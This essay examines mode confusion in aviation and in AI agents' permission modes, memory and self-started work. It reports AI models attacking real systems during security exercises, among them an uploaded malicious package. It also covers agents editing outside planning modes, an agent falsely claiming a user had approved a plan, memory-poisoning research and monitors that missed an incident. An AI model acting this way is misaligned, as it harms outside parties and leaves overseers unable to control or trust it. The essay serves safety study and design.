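Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how well airline pilots understood and kept track of the flight management system, and titled one part of their report to NASA "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" They argued that designers who add modes without helping pilots keep track of them create new kinds of error.

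A system with many modes gives the pilot more to remember, and some modes change without a direct command. During a climb, for example, an autopilot switches to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches the height the pilot set, and moving one control can change the mode of another. These changes can also be easy to miss, because the cockpit may signal them only by replacing one short label on a display with another while the pilot is looking at the runway.

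*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves and predicting what comes next. A pilot can therefore identify the mode correctly and still be confused about how it behaves or what comes next.

Endsley's 2024 breakdown of 26 cases from Gawron's list of aircraft accidents and incidents gives some idea of how often mode problems contribute. Confusion about what the automation was doing played a part in 27% of cases, and difficulty directing it played a part in 36%. The contributing factors included highly complex automation that did not behave as the crew expected or the situation required (61%), someone accidentally selecting the wrong mode or disengaging the system (38%), and the automation receiving wrong inputs (8%). The categories overlap, and the 38% may exclude cases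 in which pilots deliberately chose a mode but misunderstood what it would do.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

A deliberate choice of this kind preceded the crash of a Boeing 777 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. A trainee captain was flying, with an instructor monitoring him. Controllers had told them to keep to 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the runway, according to Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214*. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed:

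1. Five nautical miles out, the aircraft was well above the normal descent path.
2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the automation began to climb instead. He had not called out the mode change, as the NTSB's slides for its board meeting note.
3. He stopped the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
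4. The aircraft slowed and sank below the proper path. By the time the crew noticed, it was too late, the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported. A stall warning sounded, and within seconds the aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway.

Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

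The pilot had chosen the autopilot mode himself but had not foreseen that it would make the aircraft climb. When he acted to stop the climb, he also changed the mode of a different device, which switched off the protection he expected to keep the aircraft fast enough.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, included the crew's poor management of the descent and inadequate monitoring of airspeed. Even without knowing about HOLD mode, the crew could have seen from the airspeed display that they were too slow. But the board also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". Asiana argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed even after a pilot put it in HOLD mode (GBH, 2014).

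Better-informed people made the same mistake. In an account published by Informa Markets, a writer who took part in concluding the investigation reports that even the instructor who taught the captain's ground class did not understand this feature. Four years after the crash, the writer asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would start working again from HOLD with the engines at idle, and got the wrong answer. A professional can therefore know a mode's name without being able to predict its behaviour, though one captain's answer doesn't show how common the misunderstanding was.

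### Permission modes in agents

Anthropic's Claude Code has six permission modes, which the Anthropic documentation describes in unusual detail.

| Mode | What happens when Claude wants to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | File edits and common file commands in the working folder run without asking |
| Plan | Claude explores and proposes changes, and edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
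| Auto | A second model reviews actions in place of the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would have needed a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs immediately |

In a terminal, the user moves through most of these modes by pressing Shift+Tab, and a status bar shows the current one. In plan mode, pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves that mode, but if Claude has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan and Claude can start editing. A user trying to return to closer supervision could accidentally give the agent permission to proceed.

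The same label in the status bar can also mean different things. Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits, but not in a terminal session where bypass mode is available. Claude is still instructed not to edit in such a session, but if it tries to, the edit goes through without a prompt. A user therefore has to remember how the session began to know whether plan mode will block edits.

A rule that stops applying in one mode can return in another. Many programmers write "allow" rules that approve a kind of command in advance, and some of these rules cover any Python script. Claude Code suspends such broad rules when it enters auto mode, because they would let scripts avoid the second model's review, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer might follow this advice by switching from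 auto to manual, having forgotten a rule that allows every Python script. Neither the second model nor the programmer would then check the scripts, so a sensible correction would have removed a protection, as it did when the pilot pulled back the thrust levers.

Claude Code can also change how it handles approvals without the user switching modes. After the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user then approves an action, auto mode resumes. A user who has just answered a prompt might reasonably expect another before the next risky command, but the second model will approve or block that one.

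An update can change the mode a session starts in. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Terminal users see a notice about the new default once, at the top of a session. The starting mode also depends on the software's version, so the same tool could ask a programmer for approval on one computer and not on another.

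A less visible problem arises when one agent, the orchestrator, divides a job among sub-agents. Anthropic explains that the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the sub-agent, so every task looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore has the second model check the task when the orchestrator hands it over, and check the work when it comes back.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example close to the joinery firm's business. A user asks an orchestrator only to summarise invoices. One message in the inbox contains a payment request, which the orchestrator passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job is read-only. The sub-agent has valid credentials and makes the payment. The bookkeeper who had asked for the summary would believe the system was in read-only mode, although the finance sub-agent had never received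 that limit.

Other companies' products have similar differences between modes. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to turn these requests off. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions for the browser. A user who expected one mode to work like the other would therefore be wrong.

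### Reports from users

These features could cause confusion, but how often they do is harder to determine. No published study seems to have asked people which mode their agent was in and checked whether they were right.

Some users have reported that an agent acted outside the mode they had selected. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a reply confirmed a bug that let the agent start work in Plan Mode without waiting for approval. The agent also claimed, falsely, that the user had written an instruction to implement the plan. In another thread, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user reported losing files and finding almost 50 new ones. A third complaint, *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, concerns OpenAI's coding agent, whose documentation recommended Chat mode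 for talking or planning. The user took this to mean that Codex would not edit files in that mode, but it did.

The Cursor users correctly understood what planning mode should do, but the software didn't behave that way. The Codex user may have misread what the mode allowed. Training might help with a misreading, but it can't protect users when a mode doesn't work as its maker intended.

Larger collections of incidents don't separate these causes. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 52 of them, an agent left its assigned role, for instance by rewriting a document when the user wanted only advice. In another 276, an agent took a consequential step without asking. Such posts are a poor guide to how often failures happen, and the ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with what 73 experienced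 users said they had encountered. Those users also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, so the posts may miss some of the worst cases.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that in 38 of 695 incidents, users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or would do next. The study did not classify incidents by approval settings because reports rarely record those settings consistently. To count cases of mode confusion, companies would first need to include the active mode in their incident reports.

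### When the agent is mistaken

An agent can also be wrong about its situation. Anthropic designed auto mode to catch ordinary mistakes, such as an agent treating a shared resource as if it were only for testing. The joinery firm could have the same problem if it tried out the agent on a practice copy of its ledger that turned out to have a working connection to the bank.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

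The people running the exercises were therefore wrong about the environment before the models were. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models could attack.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases and gave an explanation close to mode confusion. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

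Anthropic tested the explanation by restarting the models from points in the original records and changing the evidence they saw. If a false belief caused the behaviour, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

| Model | How it described its surroundings | Effect of hints that they were real | What reliably stopped the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | It expressed more doubt but acted about as often | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet |
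| Internal research model | A replica of the internet | It sometimes stopped, but rarely | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | None | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model discounted this evidence, and its reasoning clearly identified it as coming from real systems only about 1% of the time.

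Anthropic then added stronger hints just before the model committed to the upload. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger hints. When it was told plainly that the system was on the live internet, it did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

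Mode confusion explains only part of this. The plain statement affected what the model did, so its view of its surroundings had some influence on its actions. But the model went ahead even when it had acknowledged that the target might be real. A clerk who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the payment screen is live should not press "send" to find out. Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and a better mode indicator would do little to prevent recklessness.

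The internal research model fits mode confusion better. When its assigned target shut down, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. It stopped in every run when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real, and in none when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated.

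Even here, the model interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. It treated 31% of its observations as signs that the system was real, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time treated 66% that way. The model may also have continued because it had no proper way to stop. In another replay, Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, and it used the command every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

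Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target, which had nearly the same name as the fictional company, was real. But it wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach from the exercise, and it rarely questioned this. When Anthropic added a notice to the target saying that access was not allowed, the share of runs in which the model engaged with the target fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was limited to reading information. The mistake resembles a user's misunderstanding of what a mode allows, except that the model had never received the permission it assumed.

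These results come from Anthropic's investigation of its own models, often with other models grading the outputs, and edited records can't fully reproduce the original conditions. Even so, comparing edited and unedited runs gives much better evidence than the models' own explanations. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents too. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything.

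A supervisor who relies on those explanations can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor needs to get information about whether the environment is simulated from the network or the harness, not the agent.

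### Measuring mode awareness

A designer can measure a user's mode awareness by pausing a session, hiding the status display and asking a few questions. The joinery firm could ask its bookkeeper:

- Which mode is the agent in?
- It is about to pay £300 to a supplier that isn't on file. Will it pay, ask you or stop?
- What could change the mode without your doing anything?

The firm can check the answers against the harness's settings and records. It should give more weight to correct predictions of what a mode will do than to correct names for the mode, because the 777 captain knew about HOLD and still predicted its effect wrongly. The firm should repeat the questions after an update and after a switch between modes, when old expectations are most likely to be wrong. If several people give the same wrong answer, the design is probably at fault.

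A fixed rule, such as one that requires approval for every new supplier, gives the second question a definite answer. If a second model decides instead, even a well-informed user may not be able to predict the result. Michael and Roesner found that the automatic reviewers in commercial agents offered little transparency or control, so a low score might reflect the product more than the user's attention.

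A better test than asking an agent to name its mode is to give it the same task twice, change only the evidence about whether its environment is real, and compare its actions. Asking is weaker because Mythos 5's statements changed when its actions did not. Anthropic has added exercises with faulty configurations to its pre-release testing. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so the result can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

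The joinery firm could run a similar comparison with its practice ledger. In some runs, it would add signs that the bank connection is live and check whether the agent stops before it pays. The real bank connection should be cut off during these tests. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

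## What changes when an agent keeps memory?

A note that the joinery firm's agent wrote last month can also change how it behaves, even if nobody has changed its mode or permissions. A stored note can influence the agent as strongly as a request from the bookkeeper.

### How a note becomes an instruction

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which agents with memory work. Before a task, the memory system searches its store for entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The agent then does the task. Afterward, the system writes a record of the session to the store, often after extracting facts from it, rewriting it or merging it with older entries.

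The model therefore receives the bookkeeper's request and the retrieved notes as one stretch of text. That text can contain both facts, such as "The timber merchant bills delivery separately", and instructions, such as "pay the timber merchant on the day the invoice arrives", and the model has to determine how much weight to give each.

Notes are less dependable for restraining an agent. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats stored notes as context, not as enforced configuration. A limit that must hold whatever the model decides, such as a ban on paying accounts that aren't on file, should therefore be built into the harness.

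A firm can grant memory a little at a time:

1. The agent has no memory and starts every session from the same instructions.
2. The bookkeeper writes notes, which the agent reads but cannot change.
3. The agent writes notes too, and the bookkeeper reads and corrects them before it relies on them.
4. The agent retrieves its notes and acts on them without anyone checking them first.
5. Several agents read and write the same store.

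Products don't necessarily follow this order. Claude Code loads the user's notes and its own at the start of every conversation, so someone who uses both is already at step 4 unless she regularly reads the notes it has written.

### An approval becomes a standing rule

Suppose the timber merchant adds a £45 fuel surcharge to an invoice in March. The owner agreed to it for that delivery only, so the bookkeeper approves the payment, and the agent notes "fuel surcharge from timber merchant approved". In April the agent tidies its notes and shortens this one to "surcharges approved". In June the ironmonger adds £60 to a bill for hinges, and nobody at the firm has agreed to the extra charge.

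If by then the firm lets the agent pay invoices under £500 that match their orders, the agent may count this invoice as a match and pay it. If the firm still requires a permission prompt, the agent may describe the surcharge in the prompt as already approved, citing the bookkeeper's decision from March as the reason for a payment she has never considered.

In traditional settings, consent covers one action and ends when that action is done, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026). An agent can keep using consent indefinitely if its scope isn't defined. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, measured how often an agent's own notes widen a permission when no attacker is involved. One model read an organisation's history of permissions, amendments and everyday messages, and kept notes. Another model received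 only the notes and decided whether to carry out a request. The researchers compared its decisions with a hidden ledger of what the organisation had allowed.

In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrowed the permission to lunches only. An accounting record, which could not grant permission, later listed the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The first model added refreshments to the permission in its notes, which made a $6,000 order for refreshments look legitimate.

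These are the average results for procurement, cybersecurity and finance:

| How the model kept its notes | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated as messages arrived | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated as messages arrived | 27.7% | 94.5% |
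| Structured records, updated but regularly rebuilt from the full history | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Errors accumulated when the model updated its notes as it went, which is how a working agent normally keeps them. A model that receives only its old notes and the latest messages cannot detect that an earlier note was wrong. Structured records, with separate fields for the person, purpose and amount, were easier to inspect but did not stop errors from accumulating.

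The model that acted on the notes mostly followed the permissions recorded in them. When a record wrongly showed a permission, the model carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the record, it did so in 1 of 390 trials. Using a different model for this job made a difference of less than one percentage point, so the firm should look for the fault in the notes before it replaces the model.

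A note-keeping model can also treat an agent's account of its own work as a source of permission. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the acting model's log back into the history, the note-keeping models created 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with 4 when the log entries had neutral content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but after three rounds the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out was 14.3 points lower. Confused notes can therefore lead an agent to leave legitimate work undone as well as to act without permission.

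The researchers wrote the cases to be difficult, and half of the requests were unauthorised, so the firm shouldn't expect the same 28% misuse rate from its own agent. The comparison between methods is stronger evidence, and it favours rebuilding the notes from original documents. But the timing matters. In a small procurement test, the models carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests if the rebuild came after the last misleading message, and 48.1% if two ordinary updates followed it. A stricter remedy was to discard any permission record unless every source it cited had the authority to grant permissions. This cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but also cut legitimate ones from 93.1% to 53.2%.

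The harness may also store approvals, separately from the model's notes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that an approval could carry over into later tasks and sessions. OpenCode matches later actions against the exact command the user approved. Goose matches only the tool's name, so one approval can cover very different actions.

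### Planted and outdated entries

Once the agent has copied a false account number into its notes, deleting the fraudulent email it came from no longer helps.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed false memory entries from storage to harm and then to removal in *MemSecBench*. In one example, a supplier's PDF gives a payment procedure that expires on 30 June. The agent stores the procedure as a supplier preference without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. The researchers ran 310 cases of this general kind on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model.

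| What happened | Average share |
|---|---|
| The false entry stayed in memory | 84.2% of all cases |
| The agent recalled it in a later task | 76.1% of all cases |
| The agent acted on it | 53.7% of all cases |
| Every stage succeeded, ending in the harmful result | 50.3% of all cases |
| The agent later removed it and kept the good entries | 56.1% of cases where it had stayed in memory |

The largest drop came between recalling an entry and acting on it, so the model's judgement gave more protection than the memory system did. When agents failed at removal, it was mainly because they deleted too much. They deleted the false entry in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required good entries in only 62.5%. If the joinery firm told its agent to forget a bad account number, the agent might also delete the note that the merchant bills delivery separately.

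The success of removal also depended on which parts were combined. With a memory system called A-MEM, agents on the OpenClaw harness repaired between 88% and 93% of cases, depending on the model, while agents on the Hermes harness repaired between 21% and 49%. The firm may therefore learn little from a supplier's test results about how a memory system will behave in its own agent.

Yang and colleagues found lower rates of harm. They planted one item in a document or message that the agent read in its first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Depending on the memory system, the item influenced 8% to 21% of later tasks, and at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. Much of the difference is probably because Chen and colleagues wrote later tasks that gave the agent a natural reason to look up the false entry. In another test, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with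 about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. The planted item then influenced fewer tasks in every system, because searches of the memory could return other entries instead. An agent with a new memory may therefore be easier to mislead than one with a long history.

Entries can also become false because the facts change. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a small model gave an outdated value in 61% to 66% of cases across four ways of supplying the history. *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with a stored memory, found that a model can recognise an entry as outdated and still fail to apply the new information. Models were especially prone to error when the question was worded as if the old information were still true. If the timber merchant has changed banks and the bookkeeper asks the agent to "pay the usual account", her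 wording makes the agent more likely to pay the old one.

### The agent that was tested

Suppose the firm tests its agent in January with an empty memory. By December the agent has hundreds of notes, and the January results are for the agent without them. The firm could track the number of mistakes over the year, but the invoices will have changed too, so a rise or fall might not be due to the memory.

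Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, encountered this problem when they ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron. Its unsafe replies increased over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new. They also ran those requests with no memory. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the agent without memory had answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored entry.

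Failures caused by memory generally became more common as it filled, even though nobody attacked these agents. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registry, systems that searched widely through old entries reached a rate of about 30% to 50% of requests with such failures. A system that kept only recent entries often stayed between 10% and 20%. The failures included using one patient's records to answer another and repeating an old address after someone had corrected it. Many of the requests had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are far higher than an office should expect. On a random set of requests, the rates were lower but also rose as memory filled.

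The researchers then gave agents with access to a computer 20 programming requests and up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of routine notes. As the notes grew, agents in all seven combinations of model and platform more often exposed fake passwords the researchers had planted in the agents' files. The increase was smallest with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest Claude model in the test, so newer models may do better still.

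Even an accurate note can cause harm when the agent applies it to an unrelated task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal preferences that had nothing to do with the work and checked the settings the agent chose for its tools. One scenario tested whether a note that the user liked to skim novels would lead the agent to choose a quick check over a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, 38% to 83% of the important settings got worse with such preferences in memory, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to make this effect as large as possible, so the results show that it can happen but not how often. At the joinery firm, a note that the owner hates waiting might lead the agent to choose an instant transfer over a slower one that the bank could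 still cancel.

An agent's memory can also reinforce its own bad habits. The agent may store a clumsy workaround as the normal way to do a job, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls procedural drift. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests for this kind of feedback by storing an agent's answers as new memories over three rounds of similar questions.

### Machines that adjust themselves

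Human factors researchers have studied machines whose behaviour changes during use. In adaptive automation, the machine takes on more or less of the work according to criteria set in advance, such as the operator's workload. *Adaptive automation* describes, for example, a car that hands back control when the driver stops paying attention. In adaptable automation, the person makes the change. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* compared the two in a driving simulator, where either the driver changed the steering by pressing a button or the car changed it according to its position on the road. An agent is adaptable in this sense if the bookkeeper writes its notes, and closer to adaptive if it revises them itself.

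*Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) describes the lasting problem in this research as deciding when to add or withdraw help without leaving the operator less ready to supervise. Frequent changes can add to the work of monitoring.

In an experiment described in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, people worked with an AI system over many rounds and learned what to expect from it. An update at round 75 contradicted what they had learned, and their joint performance with the system fell. The bookkeeper could have the same trouble. She may have learned to check credit notes closely because her agent gets them wrong. A new note in the agent's memory might fix that problem but introduce a mistake with surcharges, and she would then be checking the wrong invoices.

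The comparison has limits. Microsoft's update happened all at once, whereas notes accumulate gradually, and people may adjust better to small changes or may not notice them at all. Adaptive automation also follows criteria that its designers chose and can explain to the operator, but nobody at the joinery firm chose the rule "surcharges approved", and no status display shows that the agent has adopted it.

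### Seeing and deleting notes

Claude Code stores its notes as text files that users can open. According to *Auto Memory*, an unofficial guide, users can view, edit and delete these notes with the `/memory` command. Maestro, a separate program for managing coding agents, shows the same notes in a panel where users can correct errors and delete outdated entries. It offers the panel only for Claude Code, because it has no access to such notes from OpenAI's Codex or the other agents it supports.

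Even with access to the notes, deleting a false one may not remove the error, because an agent that acts on a false note may record the result in a new one. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved a later copy of it, sometimes along with the original. Deleting the original would have left those copies in place. The bookkeeper therefore needs to search all the notes for the false account number, then check that the agent no longer uses it.

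### What to test before each step

| Before the firm allows | It should test |
|---|---|
| Notes the bookkeeper writes | Whether the agent breaks a limit that appears only in the notes |
| Notes the agent writes and she checks | Whether its notes on several months of approvals match her own list, including an approval she narrowed and one she withdrew |
| Notes the agent uses unprompted | How it handles a fixed set of invoices with an empty memory, with realistic filled memories, and with seeded false entries among the real ones |
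| A store that several agents share | Whether a false entry from one agent affects the others, and whether deleting it ends the effect everywhere |

The invoices should include closely matched pairs, as in the experiment by Cerruti and colleagues. One invoice might carry the timber merchant's surcharge for the delivery the owner agreed to, and the other the same surcharge for the next delivery. An agent that pays both has applied the permission too broadly, while refusing both means it has lost the permission. As in the other trials, the agent should have no working connection to the bank.

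A deletion check should come before step 4 as well as step 5. The owner plants a false entry, lets the agent use it on practice invoices for a while, and then asks the agent to remove it. He runs the invoices again to see whether the error is gone and whether the agent has kept the correct information about each supplier.

A shared memory store needs its own test because an entry from one kind of work can affect another. When Yang and colleagues had an agent use one memory for office tasks, travel, banking and messaging, content planted in one kind of work influenced another in four of the five memory systems. A second agent with the same notes is also a poor check on the first. Cerruti and colleagues compared two acting models, which made the same decision from the same notes at least 98% of the time.

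The firm should save a dated copy of the memory each time it runs these tests. If the agent starts making odd payments in June, the owner can run the same invoices with the March copy and the current one to see whether the memory is the cause. He can also restore the March copy while he looks for the bad entry.

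## What changes when an agent starts work unasked?

Self-initiation means that an agent starts work without being asked. An agent with memory can do this by finding work in its own notes. For example, if the joinery firm's agent has a note that the firm finished a kitchen in May, and the ledger shows no bill for it, the agent can draft the bill in June.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation describe who chooses an action and who is told about it. Only Level 10 also covers who decides that a job needs doing, and at that level the computer acts without consent. An agent might draft the kitchen bill unasked, then wait for the bookkeeper's approval. It would be deciding that the job needs doing, as at Level 10, but asking permission, as at Level 5. No level combines the two, so the firm needs another way to decide when the agent may start work.

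### Schedules, events and the agent's own goals

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list three features, all announced on 29 September, that start work in different ways. People who build a website in ChatGPT can set up tasks that recur on a schedule. ChatGPT can also start a task when something changes in a connected app, for example by summarising new information in a channel the user asked it to follow. Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, accept a goal and keep working towards it between conversations.

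When an agent works on a schedule, a person has chosen both the task and the time. The main risk is that the schedule stays the same when circumstances change. An agent scheduled to pay suppliers on the last Friday of each month will do so even when a large customer has paid late and the account is nearly empty.

When an event triggers an agent, a person has chosen the kind of task, but someone else may control when and how often the agent does it. Anyone who can email the joinery firm an invoice, including a fraudster, can start its agent at any hour.

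When the agent sets its own goal, a person has given it only a broad aim, such as "keep our books in order". The agent infers from this that the firm wants to bill for the kitchen. But suppose the owner is holding the bill back until he has replaced a warped door, and has told only the customer. The agent would then calculate the bill correctly but be doing a task the owner doesn't want done.

xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, part of the documentation for the Grok Bot agent, gives three examples of work that starts without the user: a routine, a trigger and a message from another bot. If one agent's scheduled task produces a message that starts a second agent, the second agent's task can be only indirectly related to anything a person chose.

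### When is it worth acting without being asked?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz gave a rule for deciding whether a program should act unasked. His example was LookOut, a program that examined a person's email, estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be the gain from a wanted action and *C* the loss from an unwanted one, each compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is *pB*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better than doing nothing when the gain is larger:

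*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

*pB* + *pC* > *C*

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose a wanted draft saves the bookkeeper 5 minutes and an unwanted one takes her 60 minutes to trace and reverse. The agent should write the draft only if the probability that she wants it is above 60/65, or about 0.92, so being 90% sure is not enough. If she could delete an unwanted draft in one minute, the threshold would be 1/6, and the agent could reasonably write the draft when it was only 20% sure.

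An irreversible payment raises the threshold to nearly 1. At £20 an hour, the 5 minutes are worth £1.67 and the 60 minutes £20, so the threshold is still 0.92 if the bank will return a mistaken payment after an hour on the phone. If the payment is £1,840 and cannot be recovered, the threshold is 1,840/1,841.67, or about 0.9991. Acting unasked is then worthwhile only if no more than about one payment in 1,100 is unwanted. Even if the bank recovers nine in ten unwanted payments, the average loss is about £204 and the threshold about 0.992.

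Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user first. Suppose the bookkeeper needs one minute to read a request and always answers correctly. With the original 5 and 60 minutes, asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 1/5, and better than acting when *p* is below 59/60, or about 0.98. The threshold of 0.92 therefore applies only when the agent cannot ask.

But asking helps less if she approves without reading. Suppose she approves every wanted task and catches only some of the unwanted ones. With these figures, if she catches about 22% of the unwanted tasks or fewer, asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of *p*. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. A bookkeeper with her own firm's money at stake may do much better, but by this calculation a permission prompt can take more attention than it is worth.

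The rule's main weakness is its reliance on *p*, the agent's estimate of how likely the owner is to want the action. A firm can estimate the cost of a wrong payment from its records, but the agent has to estimate what the owner wants, and small errors matter a great deal when *p* is close to 1. An agent that is right 99% of the time but reports 99.95% confidence would pass the threshold for the irreversible payment and lose the firm money.

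### False alarms

Horvitz's rule treats each action separately, but an unwanted notice also affects how people respond to the next one. Alarm researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when the detector is good. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, and the agent flags 95% of the fraudulent invoices and 2% of the honest ones. It will raise about 22 alerts per 1,000 invoices, and about 20 of them will be false. The bookkeeper will learn, correctly, to expect most alerts to be false.

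Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* that most people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If the bookkeeper did the same, she would investigate about one alert in 12 and probably miss the fraud. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses in a simulation with 32 students. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. They made people less willing to respond to the aid's alarms and to rely on it when it was silent.

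An unreliable aid can be worse than no aid. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability. The figure comes from a line fitted across different tasks, so the joinery firm shouldn't treat 70% as a pass mark. It also doesn't apply directly to the fraud alerts above, because reliability in such studies usually counts the times an aid is correctly silent as well as its correct alarms. By that measure the fraud detector is about 98% reliable, although more than nine in ten of its alerts are false.

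Experienced professionals don't always stop responding to alerts when many are false. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned working controllers of possible collisions between aircraft. About 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no more likely to ignore a true alert. They had often begun to move the aircraft apart before the alert sounded. The controllers were watching the traffic themselves, so they could judge an alert against what they already knew. The bookkeeper can't do this with a task that the agent started overnight, so the laboratory results are more worrying in her case.

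### How often do people want the help?

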